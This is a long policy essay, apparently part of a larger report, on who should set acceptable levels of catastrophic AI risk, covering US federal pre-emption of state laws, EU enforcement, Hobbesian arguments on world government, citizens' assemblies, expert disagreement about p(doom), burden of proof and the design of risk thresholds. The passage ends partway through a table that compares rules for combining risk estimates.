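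### One national rule or many state rules

The industry's case starts with cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a debate on 1 December that companies need one standard they can follow in all 50 states. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. States might also define AI products differently. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that small firms would find compliance hardest and might withdraw from some states. The CCIA estimates that federal pre-emption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

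Another argument for national action is fairness. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a strict law in a large state can determine what everyone gets. A voter in Ohio has no say in California's legislature but may have to live with its choice. The worst dangers also cross state lines, which is a standard reason for national action. Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks of this kind.

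The states answer that Congress has not acted, and none of the three speakers at the December debate confidently expected a comprehensive law within a year. In the meantime, legislatures can test different approaches. A freeze would stop them from responding to new dangers. Fiefia said of its proposed length, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a June letter warning that companies would use the freeze to ask courts to strike down state protections. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them.

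The states also have a fairness argument. If a weak national law displaces a strict California one, Californians have to accept a danger their own legislature rejected. They also have no state rules to fall back on if the national regulator fails. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling.

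Both sides use evidence that only partly fits their case. About $561 billion of the CCIA's $600 billion is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which the CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025. Only a few states have frontier safety laws, and these are so alike that they cause little of the confusion Schruers describes. Their similarity also means that the states are doing little experimenting with them.

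The argument about fairness doesn't settle the matter, because under either arrangement some people live with a level of risk that their own state's representatives did not choose. A national minimum is a reasonable compromise for catastrophic risks. It protects people in every state and still lets a worried state set stricter requirements, though this adds some cost for developers and their customers elsewhere.

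### Which law is more protective

Floor pre-emption is less simple than it sounds because a safety law combines many rules, so two laws can't always be ranked by strictness the way speed limits can. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly compliance audit of any frontier developer that, over 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Illinois's law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whatever they spend. The table applies both laws to three imaginary companies that have each trained a frontier model.

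| Annual revenue and three-year AI spending | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| **$600 million and $800 million** | Yearly outside audit | No outside audit |
| **$100 million and $3 billion** | No outside audit | Yearly outside audit |
| **$20 billion and $60 billion** | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework | Yearly compliance audit, plus a licensed verifier's report on its safeguards at least every six months |

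The Illinois law is more protective for the first company, and the law from Congress is more protective for the other two. A judge who compared the laws as a whole would have to decide which companies mattered most. The judge could instead compare them rule by rule and keep the stricter version of each, but then developers would face a combination that neither legislature chose.

Even on a single issue, it can be unclear which government's rule is more protective. A state might require developers to publish detailed results of their cybersecurity tests, while a federal law requires them to keep those results confidential. Publishing the results protects the public from careless developers but also gives attackers details they could use. Whoever decides which rule is more protective has to judge which danger is greater.

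A federal floor leaves the states free to set stricter requirements, but someone above them still makes the final decision on what counts as stricter, so the new bill has to name that person or body. Courts are independent but slow, and usually act only after someone sues. The Commerce Department could act faster by publishing a list of the state laws that survive, but it belongs to an administration that has spent a year opposing state AI laws. Congress could name the surviving laws in the statute, but it would then have to amend the list whenever a state changed its law.

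### The European Union

Under European law, developers first decide what risk is acceptable, and a public authority can challenge their decision. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

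Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer of the most advanced models writes its own criteria for acceptable "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. It defines measurable levels of risk, explains why it considers a level acceptable, and allows a margin for error. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If the risk is not acceptable under these criteria, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

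Two developers that follow the Code can still choose different limits, but unlike in Illinois, a regulator can question those limits. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate and restrict models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, far more than the $3 million that Illinois can seek for a repeated violation.

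The Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise frontier models, so the EU largely has one public authority for them instead of 27 separate national regimes. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. Worldwide, however, the Commission is only one of several authorities. It cannot stop a developer from releasing a model outside the EU, where someone could still use it to attack a European hospital.

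### Hobbes on relations between states

No legislature can set a minimum standard for every country, and no court can bind every government. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes kings as being "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. He treats this as a condition of war, but he never proposes a world sovereign. He explains that rulers protect their subjects' work, so this condition does not bring the misery of life without government.

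Sætra (2022) argues in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* that Hobbes's premises give people no reason to prefer separate states if a world government would protect them better, though Hobbes himself did not go that far. He reads Hobbes as holding that only the interests of individuals have value in themselves, that a state is worth having only if it keeps people safe, and that subjects owe no loyalty to a sovereign who can no longer protect them. He cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the slow response to climate change as evidence that states are failing.

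One common objection is that states are not like people. Hobbes thought individuals were roughly equal because anyone could kill anyone else, but an assassin cannot kill a large country. Sætra replies that nuclear weapons have made whole states vulnerable to sudden destruction, and that digital technology lets foreign powers undermine them discreetly. He adds that individuals still make the political decisions, and they can die like anyone else.

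In *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, a 2016 essay in the Yale Law Journal, David Singh Grewal argues instead that Hobbes's comparison between persons and states does not commit him to a global sovereign, and that Hobbes looked to good order within each state for peace between them. This reading fits Hobbes's remark about rulers who protect their subjects' work. Applied to AI, it suggests that each country should first control its own developers, which would by itself remove many of the dangers to its neighbours.

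Grewal's reading is probably closer to what Hobbes believed, and Sætra says that his own argument is Hobbesian but not Hobbes's. Which is more useful here depends on whether states can still protect their people. Hobbes could tolerate states standing armed against each other because life inside their borders went on. A border does little to stop a cyberattack, so a model released under weak rules in one country could damage hospitals and factories in another, even if the second country is governed well.

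Even so, the case for a world government is weak in practice. Sætra concedes that states are unlikely to agree to one soon, and that creating one by conquest would probably increase the dangers it was meant to reduce. A world government might also be too large to govern well, and one on Hobbes's model need not be democratic. If the plan is judged on safety, the danger of creating a world government matters as much as the danger of going without one.

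### Whether to centralise AI governance

Countries could centralise decisions about AI without a world government by creating one international body for AI alone, as they did for trade. Cihon and colleagues looked at the history of treaties and international organisations to see when this works, comparing centralised and fragmented arrangements on six criteria.

| Criterion | What history suggests | Favours |
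|---|---|---|
| **Political power** | The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures that might conflict with its rules | Centralisation |
| **Efficiency and participation** | Hundreds of environmental agreements mean duplicated work and many meetings, which poorer countries struggle to attend | Centralisation |
| **Slowness and brittleness** | The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force | Fragmentation |
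| **Breadth against depth** | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | Fragmentation |
| **Forum shopping** | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to bodies that suited them, but campaigners also bypassed a stalled forum to ban landmines | Either |
| **Policy coordination** | One body can prevent contradictions, but separate trade agreements also grew together into the WTO over several decades | Either |

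Trade talks suggest that agreement takes longer when more governments are involved. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut, roughly eight times as long for each percentage point. The comparison exaggerates the effect of adding parties, because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property, but a treaty that took seven years would be far too slow for frontier AI.

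Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, could be easier with one authority or with many. A single authority gives companies only one place to lobby. With many, powerful companies can afford to send people to every meeting, while small countries and charities cannot. Cihon and colleagues also point out that failure does more damage when every issue depends on one institution, and that a weak institution may survive for decades and block better ones.

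They conclude that the design of a central body matters more than centralisation itself. A well-designed body with a manageable task could be better than the existing patchwork, but locking in a bad one could be worse. In 2020 they recommended that governments watch the patchwork before deciding, to see whether the different bodies contradict one another, take steps to work together, and fill gaps without being told to.

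The American states offer a partial test, although Cihon and colleagues had international bodies in mind. Coordination has gone fairly well. New York and Illinois borrowed from California, and the FRONTIER Act would use the same measure of a catastrophe as Illinois. Conflict is mainly between Washington and the states, rather than among the states. The record on gaps is weaker, since neither California nor Congress had dealt with recursive self-improvement by December.

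The most important international relationship is between the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported that the American side had announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Both powers could accept it because it leaves each of them to decide how safe its own models must be.

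The two governments meanwhile continued to treat each other as rivals. In November the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted American chips in other countries, and members of Congress from both parties pushed for tighter controls on chip sales, according to Lau and colleagues. Export controls may slow a Chinese developer, but they give the United States no say in how carefully that developer tests its models.

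## Giving the public a part in setting the level of risk

When a government sets a safety requirement for AI, the people exposed to the danger have a say mainly through elections, where AI is one issue among dozens. Some researchers want to give them a more direct say. In a June 2026 article in Stuff, two researchers at McGill University call for a regulator that can refuse a model. They want ordinary people, as well as technical experts, to set the moral standards it enforces. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who study an issue and make recommendations. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) point out that even the outside evaluators whom developers have promised to admit would judge models against risk thresholds that the developers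 wrote.

The arguments for dividing authority support giving people who bear a risk some share in the decision, but they do not supply a procedure.

### How experts and affected groups can work together

*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, set out a way to involve the public in decisions about hazards such as toxic chemicals and nuclear waste. Government agencies usually had scientists estimate a risk and summarise it for officials, and often asked the public to comment only when most of the work was done. The committee thought this could produce good answers to the wrong question. For example, the government had spent billions of dollars studying whether proposed stores for nuclear waste would leak. But many people in Nevada, where it wanted to build one, objected that it was unfair to send the waste to a state with no nuclear power plants,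 and research on leaks could not resolve that objection.

The committee recommended an analytic-deliberative process. Analysis means that experts answer factual questions with methods that others can repeat. Deliberation means that people discuss the evidence, question one another and try to persuade. The two alternate:

1. Officials, experts and affected groups decide together which question to study and which harms to count.
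2. Experts estimate the risks.
3. The whole group examines the estimate, challenges its assumptions and can ask for more work.
4. The responsible body makes its decision with the result in front of it.

The Environmental Protection Agency tried something like this in 1992 and 1993. Chlorine kills microbes in drinking water but leaves by-products, and the agency invited affected groups to negotiate limits on these by-products, with a technical committee to analyse the risks. The negotiators found that nobody knew enough about untreated water in different regions to judge the danger of disinfecting less. They proposed a provisional limit, a rule requiring large water suppliers to collect the missing data, and a date for reconsidering the limit. The same approach would suit an AI model whose risks are still uncertain.

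People without technical training can also correct an estimate. Suppose experts estimate a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that a model causes a serious hospital shutdown, assuming hospitals repair newly discovered software flaws within a week. If hospital technicians tell them that repairs take three months, the experts must raise R, the estimated risk, before anyone compares it with T, the highest acceptable risk.

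Experts have no special authority over T. The committee compares a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person with a 15% risk for each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 in both cases, and no further analysis can show which is worse.

The process informs a decision but does not determine who makes it, so a single authority could use it as easily as several bodies could. The committee did not want it used for every decision, because routine ones need little discussion and the public had long trusted the institutions that oversee airline safety. It also acknowledged that wide participation takes time and money and can help anyone who benefits from delay. In 1996, the case for the process rested more on argument than on measured results. According to the chapter on deliberation in *Understanding Risk*, there was little systematic knowledge of what works, because agencies rarely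 reported their results. Many of the committee's own examples had not been carefully evaluated, and the National Academies offered no clear definition of success.

### What developers have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write a chatbot's constitution, the list of principles used to train it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275 statements.

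To choose among these statements, software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. A statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the second. Suppose 99% of a group of 700 agree with a statement, as do 60% of a group of 300. About 87% of all participants agree, but the score is 0.99 × 0.60, or about 0.59, which is below the roughly 0.72 a statement needed to enter the constitution. A large group therefore could not easily impose a principle on a small one.

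Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The public version showed less social bias and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, which is good evidence that public input doesn't have to make a model worse. But the participants decided how a chatbot should behave, such as whether it should avoid racist remarks. Nobody asked them how high the risk of catastrophe could be before Anthropic had to withhold a model. The scoring method would also have been poorly suited to that question, because it favours statements that nearly everyone accepts, and people disagree about acceptable risk.

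The experiment had little visible effect on later decisions. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) reports that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

OpenAI's 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to develop ways of gathering public views on the use of AI. The grants produced prototypes but gave the public no vote on how safe a model had to be. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it never approached the scale OpenAI could support. She also describes two forums on generative AI that Meta ran in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. These too dealt with a product's behaviour, such as whether chatbots are open with users and how long companies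 should keep data. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week, mainly about how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. Developers could clearly ask very large numbers of people about risk if they chose to.

### Assemblies and forums in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent assembly met in French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports that the organisers, based at a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of the 734 who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend, and the organisers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted to balance age, sex, education and politics.

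Members heard from experts and two national politicians, then chose five issues themselves and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance and a task force against cybercrime. They also wanted labels for human-made work and more money for sports clubs and theatre, so that people would keep meeting in person. They did not say how much risk from an advanced model would be too much. The proposals are not binding, and the organisers call them a working basis for later debate.

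Other gatherings were less like a random sample of the public or less focused on risk. The University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI* describes a one-day event in March 2026 with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance and other fields, who attended as stakeholders rather than as randomly chosen citizens. One of their main recommendations, according to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, was for the UK government to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI.

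The campaign group Project Save the World ran a five-week "AI Risk Inquiry", whose first recommendation concerns data centres' use of energy and water (*Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations*, Peace Magazine, 2026). In November 2026, about 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, with AI as one topic among many. The Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work (*EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, The Brussels Times).

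| Exercise | What people considered | Known result | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public constitution, 2023** | A chatbot's behaviour | A test model; the company wrote the next constitution itself | Huang and colleagues; Landemore |
| **OpenAI grants, 2023** | Ways to gather views on the use of AI | Ten prototypes | Landemore |
| **Swiss assembly, 2025** | National AI policy | 20 proposals, none binding | EPFL AI Center |
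| **Edinburgh event, 2026** | Skills, infrastructure, health data and oversight | Advice to the Scottish and UK governments | University of Edinburgh |
| **AI Risk Inquiry, 2026** | Policies to deal with AI's risks | Published recommendations | Peace Magazine |
| **European panel, 2026** | Democracy, including AI | 23 recommendations to inform the Commission | The Brussels Times |

### Whom people want in charge

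In their questionnaire, the Swiss organisers also asked, "Who should bear the primary responsibility for the governance of AI and its impacts?" Of the 734 respondents, 31% chose the Swiss government, 17% independent oversight bodies, 8% the European Union, 7% international organisations and 6% technology companies. Another 27% did not know.

Only about one in ten of the people invited responded, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put some people off, so the true share of "don't know" may be higher. The question was also about *primary* responsibility, so the answers don't measure how many people would like several bodies to share the decision. Still, very few of these respondents wanted developers to be in charge. Asked a separate question, 10% had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 57% for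 universities and research institutes.

Americans seem less willing to rely on their government. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites polling in which nearly eight in ten thought it urgent for the government to regulate AI. In another survey, people trusted independent experts above both the federal government and industry to handle safeguards. Rose summarises these results without giving the exact questions, and people who want regulation soon could hold almost any view about who should write it. Democrats and independents trusted the federal government significantly less than others did, which Rose attributes to Republican control of Washington. If he is right, the survey partly measured people's opinion of the current office-holders, and November's elections may already have changed that opinion.

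Frazier (2026) argues in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of how people would judge a particular proposal. Poll respondents answer in seconds without hearing the drawbacks of a stricter limit, while assembly members have days to learn about them.

### Whether the public knows enough

The obvious objection is that ordinary people cannot judge a frontier model, and Anthropic's experiment gives it some support. In a pilot, the organisers had trouble with the data when they included people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, and trying to teach the participants did not solve the problem. The organisers then screened such people out, which improved the answers but excluded people who may be just as exposed to a cyberattack as anyone else.

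A 2026 forum post, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, argues that an assembly is well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear for the sake of its aims, and that it could also set in advance what officials may do in an emergency. The post argues that an assembly is badly suited to finding out why a safeguard failed, because that takes speed, specialist skill and sometimes secret information.

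This reply is partly right, but judging T still requires some understanding of R. Someone who cannot tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000,000 cannot sensibly choose between them, and the members of the assembly in Switzerland did not have to make such a choice. They did learn enough in four days to write detailed policies. They also came to view AI more favourably, which could reflect either better knowledge or the organisers' influence, since a centre that works on AI organised the event and supplied its main expert. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which is evidence against deliberate persuasion but does not rule out a bias that nobody noticed.

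### Who chooses the question and who can ignore the answer

Organisers can determine much of the result before anyone votes. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, cite interviews suggesting that commercial laboratories tend to consult people quickly on narrow matters, and rarely when deciding what to build. A company can leave whatever would most disrupt its business out of the consultation. In the constitution experiment, the organisers deleted the suggestion that AI should report illegal activity, because changing a constitution could not give the model that ability. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it meant that the training method limited what the public could ask for.

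The Swiss assembly avoided much of this problem by letting members choose their own issues. But they spent their time on jobs, copyright and education, so an authority looking for a limit on catastrophic risk would have learned little from them. A useful exercise would have to ask its members directly about that limit while letting them add harms that the organisers had missed. The analytic-deliberative process does this by involving affected groups while the question is still open.

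Landemore proposes that the largest AI platforms consult people worldwide and use several models to turn the answers into a draft, followed by slower deliberation among humans and a final global assembly. The speed is attractive, but AI developers would own the tools that summarise public opinion about them. She concedes that the models are not neutral, citing an *Economist* investigation that found many express more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries.

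Consulting the public achieves little if the answer has no consequences, even when the question is well framed. The McGill researchers call such consultation "participation-washing" and argue in Stuff that "input that can be overruled is not governance". The exercises in the table support this argument, since every one that produced recommendations left somebody else free to ignore them.

Older cases show that affected people can change a regulator's decision. According to the National Academies, activists and doctors during the AIDS epidemic persuaded the US Food and Drug Administration, which at first resisted, to create faster testing procedures for some new drugs. The patients wanted to accept more risk than the regulator allowed because the alternative was to die waiting. Public participation therefore does not always lead to stricter rules. The activists were also dealing with a regulator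 that had the power to approve or refuse a drug. No American agency yet has comparable power over AI models, so an assembly in the United States would have no such decision to influence.

A government can give a panel influence by making contracts depend on its choice. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three model constitutions, and a developer would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. Any member of the public could propose a constitution by collecting 100,000 signatures, so the organisers would not control the options. The plan concerns how models behave, but a similar council could choose among several risk limits after experts had estimated what each would cost. Developers could still refuse and give up the contracts.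 If the choice bound every developer, 100 people whom voters could not remove would make the final decision. A legislature could avoid that by promising either to adopt the council's limit or to explain publicly why it had not.

### Challenging a decision afterwards

The public can also influence decisions without taking part beforehand. Cohen and Suzor argue for contestability, which means that people can challenge a decision and whoever made it has to respond. The prospect of a challenge gives a developer or an official a reason to consider people they did not consult.

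Letting outside groups raise objections is valuable because no assembly can include everyone a decision affects. If 1 person in 1,000 depends on medical equipment at home, the chance that a random group of 40 includes even one such person is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4%. A patients' association can come forward on its own when it sees that a decision endangers its members. It can also object to dangers that appear only after people find new uses for a model.

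Cohen and Suzor think contestability needs three things, and AI governance in 2026 falls short on each of them:

- **People must be able to organise.** Public-interest groups lack money and technical staff, while a developer that dislikes a rule can afford both.
- **Power must be separated.** When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had to apply for a licence to the same department.
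- **Challengers need independent information.** California makes developers publish their safety frameworks, but the auditors' reports under the White House Accord go to the company's own board.

Timing is a harder problem, since a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. For the most dangerous models, people would need to see the developer's risk estimate and threshold before release, and have time to take an objection to an independent body. A fixed period, such as 30 days, would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones, and some of the evidence would have to stay secret to avoid helping attackers.

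A challenger also needs a standard to appeal to, and a threshold the developer wrote for itself is a poor one. The division of labour proposed in the forum post would help, because an assembly would set the acceptable level of risk in advance and later review whether institutions had kept within it. The review would have force only if legislators passed a law giving the assembly's limit some standing.

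## How each arrangement settles a disputed risk estimate

Whoever sets the limit on risk, someone must compare it with an estimate of the risk, and experts' estimates differ widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects well-known guesses at the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Among AI researchers, they range from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Roman Yampolskiy). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for producing such figures. Each is one person's judgement about how fast AI will advance, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will cope.

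### What the experts disagree about

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. The participants said how well they knew eight technical concepts and rated nine statements about AI, then read a short article and rated the statements again.

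Respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The two groups still shared some views. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

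Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the people who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The link is also weak in some cases. Knowing one central safety concept had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of lacking the relevant expertise.

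Whoever chooses the experts on a panel probably influences its risk estimate. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.57 for people in industry. The exact gap is uncertain because safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample and most came through the fellowship that funded the survey. The articles made no clear difference to people's views, which suggests that circulating a few papers among the panel would not produce agreement.

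Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the exact points where opposing arguments diverge. Their study covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests have included many prominent AI researchers. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and a third model combined the results. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. The study then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other speakers. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other.

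On average, about 40% of the underlying disagreements in a pair were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. The small remainder were about definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies that people would get no second chance after an existential disaster.

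Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which supports the first stage of the method more than the later comparisons. The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts. More importantly, the small share for values comes from arguments that were mostly about whether a catastrophe will happen, and hardly anyone defends extinction. Two people who both dread extinction may still disagree about whether to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of it in exchange for new medicines. The study is therefore good evidence that disputes about R, the estimated risk, are mainly about causes and the future, but it provides little evidence about disputes over T, the highest acceptable risk.

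Koçak and colleagues suggest that research can narrow disagreements about causes and that new evidence can settle disputed forecasts. A regulator deciding on a release next month may have to act before either happens.

### Who has to prove their case

While the evidence is inconclusive, the decision goes against whoever bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to show that one's claim is correct. Two people can agree on the evidence and the acceptable risk and still disagree about who should bear this burden.

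Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year. The best estimate for a model is 1 in 5,000, but anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200 is plausible.

| Who bears the burden | Figure to compare with the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents must show that the model is too dangerous** | 1 in 100,000, the low end | Release |
| **Neither side; the best estimate decides** | 1 in 5,000 | Release |
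| **The developer must show that the model is safe enough** | 1 in 200, the high end | No release |

Raman and colleagues describe the choice between the best estimate and the high end of the plausible range as part of how developers design their assessments. If that range includes the limit, they want evaluators to narrow it by testing a larger sample. This works for experiments that evaluators can repeat, such as measuring how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task, but less well for estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

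A developer can also shift the burden of proof by how it defines the danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's rule that a model is at the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat. Anyone who wants to stop the release must then show that no other tool would enable the threat. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 similarly relied on what rival models could do.

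Such comparisons are reasonable because withholding a model achieves little if attackers already have an equivalent. But Raman and colleagues warn that a baseline of existing models could let the total risk grow exponentially. If each new model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth model after today's could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as today's. Koessler and colleagues see a related problem if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, because a company could then justify its own recklessness by predicting that others will be reckless too.

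### How a risk threshold works

Setting a threshold settles some of these arguments in advance. According to Koessler and colleagues, whoever sets it has to specify the harm, the period, the area and the kind of causation that counts. Each choice changes how strict the limit is. For example, a period of 12 months suits a company's yearly planning but would miss a biological weapon that takes three years to develop. If a regulator allows a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe for each of four separate dangers, the total yearly chance can reach about 4 in 1,000.

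A threshold can also be stricter for large accidents than for small ones. The Dutch nuclear regulator accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times less likely. Industries and countries disagree on these limits, which range from 1 in 1 million a year to 1 in 100 billion for an accident that kills 1,000 people.

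Crossing a threshold could require a developer to run more tests, notify a regulator with a veto, or obtain permission, instead of triggering an automatic ban. Some industries use two thresholds. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable, and below it companies must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

Koessler and colleagues prefer regulators to set thresholds because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A company that has finished an expensive model also has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and a threshold set beforehand prevents this. But the company can then gain by producing a low estimate instead, and because estimates depend on judgement, it can do so without obviously lying.

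One remedy is to divide a scenario into steps and give each to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily aim for a particular overall estimate. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with planning and another how much it helps with acquiring the agent. But small biases compound when the steps are multiplied together. If five assessors each understate one probability by 20%, the overall estimate falls by about two-thirds. The regulator may therefore need to make its own estimate as well, which takes staff and money.

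Current risk estimates are doubtful mainly because evidence is lacking. There have been few incidents to learn from, researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and the risk of rare disasters is hard to estimate in any field. Knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and weak points in infrastructure. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues concluded in 2024 that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not yet determine them.

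### Whether the estimates have improved

The most detailed attempt to produce better risk estimates concerns cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with it. It links these quantities to AI systems' scores on two standard tests of hacking ability, so a new score would give a new estimate of yearly damage. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), argues that such figures would let decision-makers set and enforce concrete thresholds.

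In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm, but the size of the increase was very uncertain. Nine cybersecurity experts assessed one scenario, discussed their differences and then assessed it again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the chance that an attack would succeed. Their estimates also diverged more as the test tasks became harder. Uncertainty was therefore greatest for the most capable systems, where a regulator would most need a reliable figure.

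Murray and colleagues also tried replacing the human experts with language models, which would cost much less. The models' probability estimates closely matched the humans', but their estimates of quantities were often lower. The resulting estimate of total risk was lower and had less uncertainty. A regulator that used language models to save money might approve AI systems that a human panel would have stopped.

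Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They hope that publishing the numbers will let experts identify the specific assumption they disagree on, which is more useful than comparing one person's 0% with another's 99%. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still found a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the wider field.

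Some critics doubt that better methods will ever be enough to settle disputed estimates. In a student paper, *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that some AI harms are too uncertain for anyone to calculate their probability. This may be true of extinction, but a regulator still has to allow or forbid the model, and allowing it means treating the risk as tolerable.

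### Three teams and one threshold

Suppose three equally qualified teams estimate the yearly chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. The pessimistic team arrives at 1 in 100, the middle team at 1 in 10,000 and the optimistic team at 1 in 1,000,000. The law forbids release if the chance is above 1 in 1,000.

| Rule for combining the estimates | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Median (the middle estimate)** | 1 in 10,000 | Release |
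| **Geometric mean (the cube root of the three multiplied together)** | 1 in 10,000 | Release |
| **Arithmetic mean (the sum divided by three)** | About 1 in 297 | No release |
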